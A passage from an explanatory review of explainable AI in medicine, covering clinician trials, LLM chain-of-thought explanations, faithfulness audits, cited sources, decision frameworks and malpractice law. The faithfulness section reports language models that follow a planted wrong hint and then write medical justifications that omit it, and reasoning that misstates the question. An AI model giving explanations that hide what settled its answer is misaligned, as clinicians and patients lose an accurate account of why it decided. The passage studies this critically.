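Experiments also show that trust and accuracy can change independently. In the breast imaging experiment, trust stayed about the same while accuracy fell. Senior clinicians in the insulin experiment became more confident without becoming noticeably more accurate. In an earlier dermatology experiment by the same group, explanations increased trust and confidence, but Chanda and colleagues note that the gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. The general practitioners in the 2021 pilot study became more confident even when they followed wrong advice.

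Clinicians may not know whether an explanation has affected them. Nagendran and colleagues asked the intensive care doctors in their study how useful they had found the explanations, and the answers did not correlate with how much the explanations had influenced the doses they prescribed. The researchers doubt that such self-reports are a valid way to evaluate explanations for clinical experts.

A trust rating can also measure how much clinicians agree with the AI. Rezaeian and colleagues asked clinicians after each image how much they trusted the AI's suggestion and how much they agreed with it. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Most of the time, the clinicians seem to have trusted the suggestions they already thought were right. Such a rating doesn't measure whether they would have trusted the tool when it was right and they were wrong, which is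 when a patient has most to gain from it.

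## Written explanations from language models, 2023 to 2026

Most of the explanations in those experiments were pictures, scores or short lists. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can explain a diagnosis in ordinary sentences that clinicians can read without special training. It is a neural network that has learned from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next, and it produces both the diagnosis and the explanation this way, one small piece of text at a time. Nothing in this process guarantees that the explanation describes how the model reached the diagnosis.

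Many written explanations take the form of a chain of thought, a series of steps that the model writes before its answer. Researchers introduced the technique in 2022 because it improved answers to difficult questions, and developers of medical systems have since also presented it as an explanation. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025), for example, describes a model that lists findings from a picture of the skin, compares possible diseases and then gives a diagnosis. The paper presents this as a way to make diagnosis interpretable. In principle, a chain of thought has an advantage over a heat map because the model writes the steps first, so the answer can depend on them.

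### A good argument for a wrong diagnosis

Suppose a language model examines the X-ray of the 70-year-old woman with a cough. It writes that there is a cloudy area in her lower left lung, that she has a fever and a cough, that these findings suggest an infection, and that the most likely diagnosis is therefore pneumonia. Each step follows from the ones before. But if the cloudy area is a scar from her old operation and a urinary infection is causing the fever, the diagnosis is wrong. The mistake is in the first step, and the doctor can't find it by checking the logic, so she has to look at the X-ray herself.

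Language models often seem to make diagnostic errors because they misread the image. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (2026), dermatologists reviewed the wrong diagnoses that language models had made from real consultations. Most of the errors came from missing or misreading important features in the image, not from faulty reasoning afterward.

### Radiologists with step-by-step reasons

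Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment on the form of written explanations, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. In late 2025 they gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, for 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from OpenAI's GPT-4.

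| Advice | Radiologists | How often GPT-4 was right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | | |
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points higher (not significant) |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 30 | 65% (first), 80% (any of the five) | 2.5 points higher (not significant) |
| One diagnosis with a chain of thought | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points higher |

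The chain-of-thought group also did 7.2 points better than the group that saw only a diagnosis, but the difference was no longer statistically significant at the usual level once the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons (a chain of thought) help physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with a list of five possible diagnoses. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw the list adopted its first diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, while those who saw a chain of thought adopted the model's diagnosis 30% of the time. Radiologists who saw a diagnosis with almost no explanation did about as well, adopting it 25% to 31% of the time.

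Showing the chain of thought seems to have helped radiologists mainly when the advice was correct. They followed correct diagnoses 91% to 94% of the time when they saw the reasoning, compared with 81% to 90% when they saw only the diagnosis. They were just as likely to follow a correct diagnosis when the reasoning contained mistakes. Either they didn't check the steps closely or they had already recognized the disease in the image.

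The chain-of-thought group also received slightly better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason in steps made it right on 16 of the 20 cases instead of 15. The group was still ahead after the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct. They then looked only at cases where all three kinds of advice were right or all three were wrong. On those cases, radiologists without advice scored 78%, compared with 90% for those given a bare diagnosis, 96% for those given the list and 94% for those given a chain of thought. The chain of thought had no significant effect. The researchers note that this comparison leaves out the cases where the advice could have made the most difference.

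The paper describes the study as a proof of concept. It covered one specialty and one session with written cases, and it did not measure the harm that wrong decisions would cause. Each kind of advice went to a different small group of radiologists, so some of the gap could reflect chance differences in skill. On these 20 cases, GPT-4 alone did better than any of the groups, including those it advised, so a radiologist who copied all its answers would have beaten the average of those who tried to judge the advice.

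### How lay people and doctors respond to wrong advice

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared written explanations with other kinds for two groups of users. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs showed melanomas or harmless moles. Each saw 12 images, and the AI classified ten of them correctly. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the AI's prediction alone or with a heat map, similar images or a written explanation.

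| What participants saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| With written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Written explanations helped participants most when the AI was right and harmed them most when it was wrong, which is the pattern expected of explanations that persuade. By the accuracy formula, these figures mean that participants would do better with the written explanation than with the prediction alone if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. The AI in the experiment was well above that level, so the written explanation gave the best overall result despite making the AI's errors the most dangerous.

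A separate network classified each image, and GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, then wrote reasons for the result. GPT-4V therefore could not report how the network had reached that result. In one case the network wrongly classified an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote in its explanation that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, and the mole looked irregular, so a lay reader had no obvious reason to doubt the diagnosis.

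*When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (DHInsights, 2026), a news account of the published study, reports that the written explanations often made lay participants more confident in wrong answers. These participants also found vague or generic explanations more convincing, according to *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (MIT IMES). This may be because a vague sentence is easier to match to an ambiguous picture.

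In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors diagnosed diseases from photographs, with no other information about the patients. Without help, they were right only 11.5% of the time. A prediction alone raised their accuracy by 25.8 points, and a prediction with a written explanation raised it by 17.7 points, but the difference was not significant. Wrong predictions hardly changed the doctors' accuracy, whatever explanation came with them.

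Xu and colleagues attribute this resistance to medical expertise. Their evidence is that 320 medical students relied on the AI more than the doctors did on the same task. But the difficulty of the task may also have contributed. Bad advice can't lower accuracy much when doctors are right about only one image in nine, because replacing one wrong diagnosis with another leaves their accuracy unchanged. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that doctors would resist bad advice on cases they can normally diagnose.

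One clear benefit of the written explanations was that the doctors' confidence matched their accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 when they worked without AI. It also mattered whether doctors saw the AI's advice before forming their own opinion. When they did, a larger share of them were right, but only on images the AI got right. This increase was largest with written explanations, at 19 percentage points, which supports the suggestion that doctors record their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice.

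Training in AI may not be enough to protect physicians from a language model's flawed suggestions. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which such suggestions lowered accuracy even though the participants had been taught AI literacy.

### Whether the stated reasons match the computation

A language model's reasons could be both persuasive and faithful. Researchers test for faithfulness by changing something in the question and seeing whether the answer and the stated reasons change with it.

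*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The models answered in steps and supported each step with a short quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer.

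That figure overstates the problem, because a reason can contribute to a diagnosis even if removing it wouldn't change the result. A doctor might diagnose pneumonia from a fever, a cough and a cloudy area on an X-ray, for example, and reach the same diagnosis without the cough. Afolabi and colleagues accept that deleting one item at a time gives only a lower limit on how much the stated reasons contributed.

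Their other main test, which is harder to dismiss, added a line to each question saying that a particular wrong option was correct. ChatGPT chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. The explanations usually left out the hint, even though it had decided the answer, and gave a medical argument instead.

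In a real consultation, a referral letter with a mistaken diagnosis could have a similar effect to such a hint. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* reports that models often relied too heavily on incomplete or misleading notes from referring clinicians. If a model repeats the letter's diagnosis and its explanation doesn't mention the letter, the next doctor may mistake the answer for an independent second opinion.

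In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a larger audit, of 14 models. These included general models such as Llama-3.1-8B, medical models such as BioMistral-7B, a version of DeepSeek-R1 trained for reasoning, and the commercial models GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers changed a medically relevant detail in each question, such as the patient's age or the severity of a symptom, and checked whether the new detail appeared in the chain of thought.

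In one example, Llama correctly chose acetazolamide as the drug that prevents acute mountain sickness. When "acute" was changed to "chronic" in the question, Llama's reasoning still discussed acute mountain sickness, and it gave the same answer. Across the models with visible reasoning, 72.9% of such changes affected neither the reasoning nor the answer. The figure ranged from 26% for one medical model to 96% for another, and was 51% for the DeepSeek model. Damaging the chain of thought left accuracy about the same, and the models were no less accurate when they answered directly. These two results suggest that the answers often didn't depend on the written steps.

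However, keeping the original answer was usually reasonable. Two clinicians checked 197 of the altered questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. Like a doctor, a model might also leave out a patient's new age because it makes no difference to the answer. The mountain sickness example is more serious because the reasoning stated something false about the question. Most of the models in this audit are small, so the results may not apply to the largest commercial ones.

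Researchers outside medicine disagree about what such tests prove. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a reply according to which a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint. A short explanation can leave out one influence and still be accurate about the others, but a doctor deciding whether to rely on an answer most needs to know what settled it, and in the hint test the explanation usually left that out.

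### What a doctor gains by asking questions

Written explanations make it more plausible that clinicians will read explanations correctly, which is one part of the prevailing view. A doctor is less likely to misread a sentence than a red patch on a heatmap. If she doesn't understand the sentence, she can ask for a simpler version, or ask why the model ruled out heart failure, in a freer conversation than MYCIN allowed.

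MYCIN answered questions from a record of its own steps, but a language model answers a follow-up question by generating more text, which may be a new justification rather than a report of how it reached its prediction. Written explanations therefore weaken the claim that the explanation shows why the model made its prediction. They also weaken the claim that doctors will accept right outputs and reject wrong ones, because a model can write equally fluent reasons for both.

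Ease of reading is not a sign of quality either. Afolabi and colleagues asked five physicians and ten lay people to rate answers to questions that patients had posted online. The more accurate and complete the physicians considered ChatGPT's answers, the harder the lay people found them to understand.

*Position* (2026), which calls for developers to train language models for consistency, describes a test in which researchers change a factor that the model cited as decisive and check whether its answer changes as the explanation implies. A doctor could do something similar. If the model cites a fever as decisive, she can remove the fever from the case description and ask again in a new conversation. She can also leave out the referring doctor's diagnosis to see whether the model reaches it independently. She would learn more from these checks than from another paragraph of reasons, but she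 may not have time for them.

Asking a model how sure it is seems less useful. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) found that three models' confidence ratings averaged 4.1 to 4.2 out of 5 and varied little between cases that dermatologists found easy and those they found hard. A clinic that referred patients to a specialist only when the model's reported confidence was low would miss many doubtful cases.

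### Citations as a different kind of help

A language model can also cite sources. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents and gives the most relevant passages to the model, which writes an answer citing them. The doctor can then check whether a cited passage supports the claim, so how the model arrived at the claim matters much less. If a guideline recommends a drug for patients like hers, that is a good reason to prescribe it, even if the model chose the drug for some other reason.

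Chanda and colleagues tested this with CORA, a system that uses guidelines and a textbook to answer questions about skin disease. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

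CORA's answer was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who checked a question thought that at least one cited passage supported it, and 65.8% of the time when they found no support. A doctor who reads the passages can therefore learn something about whether to rely on the answer, which is more than researchers have shown for most heat maps. But the physicians judged only 60.6% of the individual passages to be supportive, so a citation is weak evidence for an answer until somebody reads the passage.

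The difficulty came when a passage seemed to support a wrong answer.

| Situation | At least one passage seemed supportive | No passage seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong at first, CORA right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right at first, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

A cited passage can be about the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct, and the physicians did not reliably notice when this happened. Chanda and colleagues think such a citation may be more dangerous than no citation because it makes the answer look verified.

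The figures for wrong answers come from only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not control which passages seemed supportive. A physician who was already unsure of her answer may have been more likely both to see support in the passage and to change her mind. The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the citations, the answers themselves or a second look at the question. The researchers propose an experiment that would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or merely concern the same topic.

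The conditions also encouraged checking. The software highlighted the relevant sentences, and the physicians had to rate every passage before they could continue. In a busy clinic, many doctors would probably see the reference and not check it. Citations also suit some questions better than others. A doctor can use a guideline to confirm which antibiotic to use for pneumonia, but not to determine whether the cloudy area on this woman's X-ray is an infection or an old scar.

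## From reading outputs correctly to deciding well, 2021 to 2026

Suppose the doctor in the X-ray example learns that the scar did not affect the 80% figure, and that the figure is accurate for patients like hers. She still has to decide whether to start antibiotics. That depends on how well the patient would tolerate them, whether the patient could come back tomorrow if she got worse, and what the patient wants. Some critics think the prevailing view neglects these questions about the patient because it concentrates on the model.

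McCradden and Stedman (2024), in *Explaining decisions without explainability?*, give the example of a tool that predicts whether a patient can go home without needing readmission within 48 hours. Two patients receive the same prediction. One lives in the city center and has private insurance, while the other lives in a rural area, is underinsured, and tends not to seek care when she needs it. If the prediction is wrong, the first can easily return to the hospital, but the second may not. The doctor could understand perfectly why the tool rated both patients as ready to go home and still make a bad decision about the second.

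McCradden and Stedman conclude that current explanations of single outputs are not sufficient for good decisions and may not be necessary. They also worry that giving more weight to a tool's output draws attention away from the patient's wishes, culture and circumstances. They do not oppose research on explanations. In the University of Adelaide's *Assessing what makes a reasonable decision with AI*, McCradden says she is optimistic about where the field can go, but that requiring explanations of individual predictions is a problem for now.

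### An infant on a ventilator

Both had worked on an interview study at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, where researchers had earlier asked ten clinicians what they wanted from explanations. The new study began in 2021 and had 16 participants: ten physicians, three nurses, two respiratory therapists and a machine-learning specialist. Most interviews lasted about two hours and simulated the handover of an intensive care patient.

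The patient was Siri, an imaginary four-month-old with trisomy 18, a genetic condition that can disturb breathing. Siri had needed breathing support since birth and had recently had heart surgery. The participants had to decide whether to extubate Siri (remove the breathing tube). They first made a plan without AI. The researchers then told them that a model gave Siri a 60% chance of successful extubation, defined as not needing the tube again within 48 hours. Finally, they showed the participants seven visualizations about the model and its prediction.

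Nearly all the participants considered the prediction broadly legitimate, and nearly all chose to leave the tube in for the time being because they thought the team could do more to prepare Siri first. The model estimated the chance of success if the tube came out now, but the clinicians also wanted to know whether they could improve that chance. If a few more days of preparation would raise it to 75%, waiting could be the better choice even though the model's estimate of 60% was correct. This decision would have been hard to classify in an experiment that recorded only whether clinicians followed or overrode the model.

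The meaning of the 60% also depended on the goals of care, which Siri's parents would set with the clinicians. If the parents wanted every available treatment, doctors could replace the tube if extubation failed. If they had decided against another intubation, failure could mean death. Several participants also wanted airway specialists nearby, and some would have asked a more senior colleague to remove the tube.

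From the interviews, the researchers built a framework of six categories for clinicians to consider when they use a prediction.

| Category | Questions a clinician might ask about Siri |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | How does trisomy 18 affect breathing, and how good is the research? |
| Context | What does the bedside examination show, what do the parents want, and who is on duty? |
| The AI tool | How did its developers test it, and how well has it worked in this unit? |
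| Medical knowledge applied to this patient | Are these readings normal for Siri, and has the team prepared Siri as well as it can? |
| Knowledge represented in the model | Did the model use the right inputs, and are the records behind it reliable? |
| Context represented in the model | Could a harmless disturbance in a sensor signal have affected the prediction, and does the prediction fit the goals of care? |

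The categories have no fixed ranking. The clinician weighs them by asking which choice offers the patient the best balance of benefit and risk, given the goals of care. An explanation of the output could help with the questions in the last two rows, but the clinician has to answer the rest from other sources.

The researchers say their framework requires neither a perfect model nor an explainable one. Nearly all participants said they would like to know how the model had computed its prediction for Siri, but many seemed to be asking out of curiosity. They most consistently wanted to know how well the model had performed in their own unit. Regulatory approval reassured some a little, while others considered it far too low a standard. One experienced physician repeated London's argument that doctors have long used things that work without understanding how. A few participants felt strongly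 that they would not accept a black box.

### Two explanations that disagreed

The researchers had deliberately made two of the seven visualizations contradict each other. One suggested that trisomy 18 hardly affected Siri's risk, and the other showed it as an important factor. Siri's history of difficult intubations was a clue that the second was right.

Many participants did not notice the contradiction. When the researchers pointed it out, some assumed the model had detected something they had missed, which is a sign of automation bias. Others used their medical knowledge to reject the misleading visualization, or began to doubt the model. Nearly all the participants from cardiac critical care found that visualization odd. Otherwise, noticing the contradiction was not clearly related to experience or professional role.

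Participants who saw a list of the most important features also could not tell whether a feature had contributed to the 60% chance of success or the 40% chance of failure. They often chose whichever reading fit what they already believed. The prevailing view depends on clinicians interpreting explanations correctly, which these experienced clinicians often could not do. Most of them still reached a defensible decision because they relied on much more than the explanation.

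Siri was imaginary, so no outcome could show whether waiting was right, and the study can establish at most that it was defensible. The researchers defined a good decision as one that is legally reasonable and ethically justifiable, and they did not test whether clinicians who use the framework make better decisions. They also note that the hospital's strong ethics culture and prominent AI program may have influenced the answers.

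### When an accurate forecast harms patients

Several participants worried about what a model might have learned from earlier children with trisomy 18. If doctors often withdrew treatment because they expected such children to die, the records will show many deaths. A model trained on those records will predict a poor outcome for the next child, and doctors may withdraw treatment again. Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues showed mathematically that a prediction model can harm patients in this way while still distinguishing well between those who live and those who die.

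Suppose a hospital has 100 patients in group A and 100 in group B, all with the same disease. In group A, 40% survive with treatment and 20% would survive without it. In group B, 80% survive with treatment. The hospital has always treated everyone, so a model trained on its records correctly predicts 40% survival for group A and 80% for group B. Doctors then decide that treatment is not worthwhile for patients with a forecast as poor as 40%, and stop treating group A.

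| | Deaths in group A | Deaths in group B | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors treat everyone | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Doctors treat only group B | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.80 |

Twenty more people die after the change, but the model appears to have improved. The AUC is the share of pairs, each made up of one survivor and one patient who died, in which the model ranks the survivor higher, with ties counting as half. There are now 100 survivors and 100 deaths, which make 10,000 pairs. The model ranks 6,400 pairs correctly and gives both patients the same forecast in 3,200, so the AUC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

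A different check would show that the model's probabilities were no longer accurate, since it predicted that 40% of group A would survive and only 20% did. But the hospital might conclude that the forecasts were simply too high and retrain the model on the new records. The model would then predict 20% survival for group A, and 20% would survive. A faithful explanation would show that membership in group A had lowered the forecast. A doctor could read both correctly, withhold treatment, and halve her patient's chance of survival.

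She would be wrong to treat a poor forecast as evidence that treatment does little good. Treatment saves 20 of every 100 patients in group A. If 75% of group B would survive without it, treatment saves only five of every 100 there, although group B has the much better forecast. To decide well, the doctor needs to know how likely the patient is to survive *with each option*. The pneumonia case involved the same confusion in reverse, because intensive treatment had made patients with asthma look safe.

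The example makes the extreme assumption that every doctor obeys the forecast. If some doctors continued to treat patients in group A, researchers might eventually find the benefit in the records, though they would have to account for any differences between treated and untreated patients.

### Testing the whole intervention

The hospital in the example could have discovered the harm by counting deaths, which rose from 80 of 200 patients to 100 of 200 after doctors began using the model. Counting deaths tests both the model and what doctors do with it. McCradden, London and others have proposed that hospitals judge the whole of what they call the "intervention ensemble", which includes the AI tool, the staff who use it, its place in their workflow, and the follow-up that patients receive.

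The idea comes from prescribing drugs. McCradden and Stedman point out that a doctor needs to know that a drug works, in which patients, at what stage of the disease, and with what side effects. A drug that is safe with regular blood tests may be dangerous without them. Similarly, an extubation model might help in a unit where airway specialists are always available and do harm in one where nobody can quickly replace the tube. A trial of the whole intervention would compare infants in units that use the model, along with its staff and procedures, to infants in units that don't.

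Such a trial could be slow and expensive, and its result might not last, because a software update or a shortage of night staff would change the intervention. The hospital would then have to judge whether the old evidence still applied. A trial of the whole intervention also can't easily show which part caused a good or bad result. Even so, the proposal addresses a weakness in many defenses of validation, in which writers treat an accuracy score as evidence that patients benefit.

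### Whether clinicians only lack information

If staff and procedures matter this much, better information about the model can solve only part of the problem. Mingels, Piehl and colleagues reached this conclusion in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (2026) by reanalyzing their 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. Their original study asked what information clinicians need, assuming that more and better information would lead to safe and appropriate use. They now criticize that assumption as an example of the "deficit model", the idea that people mistrust a new technology because they don't know enough about it.

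The clinicians were more interested in what to do with a model's output than in how the model worked. They wanted to know the model's limits, which patients it suited, and how much weight to give its output compared with their own judgment. The AI experts put more emphasis on performance measures. Most of the clinicians felt unable to assess a model themselves, so they had to trust its developers or the bodies that approved it. One clinician wanted clear stages of clinical testing, like the three phases of drug trials.

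Some clinicians had learned about a tool by experimenting with it, which Mingels and colleagues call "tinkering". One clinician described entering an age of 70 for an 80-year-old patient who seems unusually fit, to see what the tool predicts. This shows how much the output depends on age, much as a counterfactual explanation would. But the new prediction is for a typical 70-year-old in the training data. A clinician who uses it to choose a treatment is assuming that a fit 80-year-old does equally well, which nobody has tested.

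The deficit model is better described as incomplete than as wrong, because the interviews also contain some support for it. One AI expert thought that most doctors know a higher AUC is better but believe a model's AUC applies equally to every patient. Doctors who believe this lack important information, and a clear table of results for different patient groups could help them.

Only eight of the 26 invited clinicians took part, all from academic hospitals or specialized institutes, and Mingels and colleagues suspect that enthusiasts were overrepresented. The original questions were about information needs, so the interviews give only indirect evidence about institutions and responsibility.

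### Tools that support reasoning

Several researchers want to change what the tool does instead of adding explanations to its answers. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, argue that most "decision support" is misnamed, because it gives doctors a finished conclusion that competes with their own judgment. They also object that many tools treat a patient's illness as a series of separate moments. For example, a patient who is recovering and one who is getting worse may have identical measurements one morning, and a model that uses only those measurements will give both the same prediction.

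Sokol and colleagues suggest tools that would let a doctor explore how a patient's condition might change with different treatments or test results. They also recommend "cognitive forcing", or interrupting a quick judgment to make the doctor consider evidence against it. In the X-ray example, the software might prompt the doctor to consider what else could have caused the cloudy area before it shows any diagnosis. They still prefer models that people can read directly to black boxes, and they did not test such a tool.

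Rubegni and colleagues took a similar approach in a prototype for diagnosing thyroid disease, which they designed with eight people, including two clinicians. It uses familiar explanation methods, such as feature importance, counterfactuals and similar past cases, to help a clinician examine possible diagnoses without recommending one. The prototype shows that designers who reject the "answer plus justification" design can still use explanation methods to help doctors test their own ideas.

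Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, studied how such information affects doctors' thinking. They observed and interviewed six intensive care teams, then asked 25 physicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat complex sepsis cases. They built several interfaces from eight kinds of "reasoning cue", including unusual features of the case, what other doctors had done, and recommended plans. In one interface, the doctor selected a treatment plan and saw the patient's predicted risk of needing a second-line drug under that plan.

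Some cues helped physicians resolve contradictions in a case, while others led them to consider alternatives or favor a particular plan. Physicians valued cues that fit the decision they were facing and added to what they already knew. These findings can help designers, but they cover how physicians reasoned and how useful they found the cues, not whether patients did better. A risk predicted for each plan could also mislead physicians. If they tend to give one treatment to sicker patients, past records may make that treatment look harmful unless the developers correct for how sick the patients were.

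### Nine infants in Norway

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers can misjudge what clinicians want. The researchers spent 18 months following a team in Trondheim that was developing a system to predict cerebral palsy, a lasting disorder of movement, from a three-minute video of an infant. The system gives a risk from 0% to 100%. Specialists usually cannot diagnose cerebral palsy confidently until a child is between one and two years old, but earlier treatment takes advantage of the young brain's ability to adapt.

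The developers expected clinicians to want technical explanations from methods such as SHAP, LIME or Grad-CAM. But when asked what they needed, the clinicians couldn't say. The developers therefore showed three clinicians predictions for real infants, without explanations, and waited for questions. To limit the effect on care, they showed each prediction only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment.

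The first infant prompted little discussion because everyone agreed with the predicted risk of 1%. The model also predicted 1% for the second, but the clinicians had noticed some slightly worrying signs. One asked if she could see what the model had detected in the video, so that she could compare it with her own thinking.

The developers then watched the clinicians settle a disagreement. One replayed a ten-second clip until her two colleagues also saw the sign that worried her. Hardly anyone described the sign in words. This gave the developers the idea for a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second section of the video, so that clinicians could go straight to the highest-risk sections and rewatch them.

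For the third infant, the overall risk was 8% and the graph rose near the end. The clinicians replayed that section and saw a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence when there are no other signs. They now understood why the risk might not be zero, but they still thought the infant was healthy.

For the eighth infant, the system predicted a 76% risk of cerebral palsy, but the clinicians thought the risk was low. One clinician's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and carried out a standard assessment of the infant's movements, and the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to watch the child more closely.

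In this example, the prediction led to a second look instead of simple acceptance or rejection. The paper doesn't report whether the eighth infant developed cerebral palsy, so we can't tell whether the second look was more accurate. The clinician's first reaction suggests how easily an expert can assume the machine is right.

Sporsem and colleagues warn of an "illusion of understanding". The graph shows when the predicted risk rose, but not which movement raised it. The clinicians saw a clenched fist, but the model may have responded to something else in the same five seconds. A heat map that highlights part of a lung has much the same problem, because it leaves the doctor to supply the reason. One advantage of the graph is that each point is the system's own prediction for that part of the video, not an estimate by a separate method.

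The case is therefore evidence against assuming that clinicians want technical explanations, but weak evidence that they want no explanation at all, because the request to see what the model had seen was a request for an explanation of some kind. The study included only nine infants and three clinicians, so it can't show how the system would work elsewhere. Two of the authors were among the people studied, and the hospital and university may profit if the system reaches the market.

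### What counts as reasonable care

Courts also consider more than whether an output was right. McCradden and Stedman explain that malpractice requires a failure to meet the standard of care, which depends on what a similar physician with similar resources would have done in the same circumstances. A reasonable decision can therefore have a bad outcome without being malpractice. In the discharge example, a court might ask whether the doctor considered how hard it would be for the rural patient to return, because the doctor could reasonably have known about that difficulty.

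They apply the same standard to a doctor who asks ChatGPT for possible diagnoses. Using it to get ideas is much like using a search engine, but accepting its answer as definite would be as unreasonable as treating a random search result as the diagnosis. They say the doctor should consider whether her decision would be reasonable without ChatGPT, what other evidence supports it, and how to limit the harm if it is wrong. They also advise doctors to record their reasons.

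Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that under English law a doctor has no duty to follow a tool just because it is accurate. In *Bolam* (1957), the court held that a doctor is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. *Bolitho* (1997) added that the opinion must have a logical basis. A tool that is more accurate than the average doctor may not be more accurate than a particular doctor with a particular patient, and the available test results can rarely show whether it is.

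Berz would recognize a duty to follow a tool's advice only if the doctor is using the tool lawfully and for a suitable patient, and can understand, in clinical terms, why it made the recommendation. The tool must also have been endorsed by a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which issues guidance for the health service in England. Even then, the doctor may depart from the advice, but she should have a good reason. The clinicians who kept Siri on the ventilator could easily have given one, since they expected waiting to improve the odds.

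The condition about understanding is mostly compatible with McCradden and Stedman's claim that good decisions may not need explanations, because the two positions concern different questions. McCradden and Stedman hold that a doctor may reasonably take an unexplained prediction into account, and Berz proposes that she should not be legally blamed for disregarding one. The positions come closer to conflict when a doctor follows an unexplained output in a life-threatening case. Berz thinks the doctor may then have to investigate further, although confirmation from an examination or another test could be enough.

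Berz suggests that SHAP, LIME and heat maps can provide the necessary understanding, but accepts that they can also overwhelm doctors or distort their judgment. This part of the argument is vulnerable, because a heat map that doesn't match the model's calculation gives a doctor no sound reason to follow the model. Showing her such a map could even increase her legal risk. Berz thinks a doctor may be liable if she ignores a map that contradicts the tool's diagnosis, so an unreliable map could force her to order tests for no medical reason.

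These arguments are about how courts should decide such cases, which few courts have yet had to do. McCradden and Stedman expect judges to consider more than a tool's accuracy and whether the doctor followed it, at least until case law sets a standard for using that particular tool.

### Replies to the wider view

Defenders of explainability can reply that nobody meant an explanation to replace knowledge of the patient. Amann and colleagues, for example, expect doctors to compare an explanation with their own experience. This is a fair defense of the more careful writers, so the objection works best against the strong claim that valid predictions and correctly read explanations are enough, and leaves open the milder claim that explanations help.

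The Toronto framework doesn't require explainability, but it may still need something like explanations. To judge whether the model represented Siri properly, a clinician has to know which inputs it used and how it turned a genetic diagnosis or a written note into data. Participants also wanted the tool to distinguish the risks they could reduce from those they couldn't. Documentation could supply some of this information, but not the part that concerns Siri's own prediction.

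The framework is also long. Its authors admit this and expect clinicians to absorb much of it as they gain experience with a tool. That might work for an extubation planned over several days, but a doctor responding to an alarm can't consider six categories of questions, and nobody has shown that she would decide better if she did. Researchers could test this by giving the framework's question guide to a random half of a group of clinicians and showing everyone the same mix of right and wrong predictions. Like many explanation methods, the framework is plausible, but there is little evidence that it improves decisions.

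Participants most wanted to know the tool's record with their own patients, but that record often doesn't exist. Berz notes that validation is inconsistent and that clinicians can rarely judge whether a tool's training data represent the people they treat. For rare conditions, even a diligent hospital may have too few patients. Suppose a unit had extubated ten infants like Siri and six had done well. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, so the local record would be a weak check on the model's 60%. Pooling results from many hospitals would give a more precise figure, but that figure would no longer describe the clinician's own unit.

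Some clinicians in the Toronto study said they would refuse a black box however well it performed. A hospital can't dismiss this as a misunderstanding, since these clinicians will be accountable for what happens to their patients. But their refusal doesn't show that an explanation would improve their decisions. If a readable model performs about as well, the hospital can avoid the conflict by choosing it.
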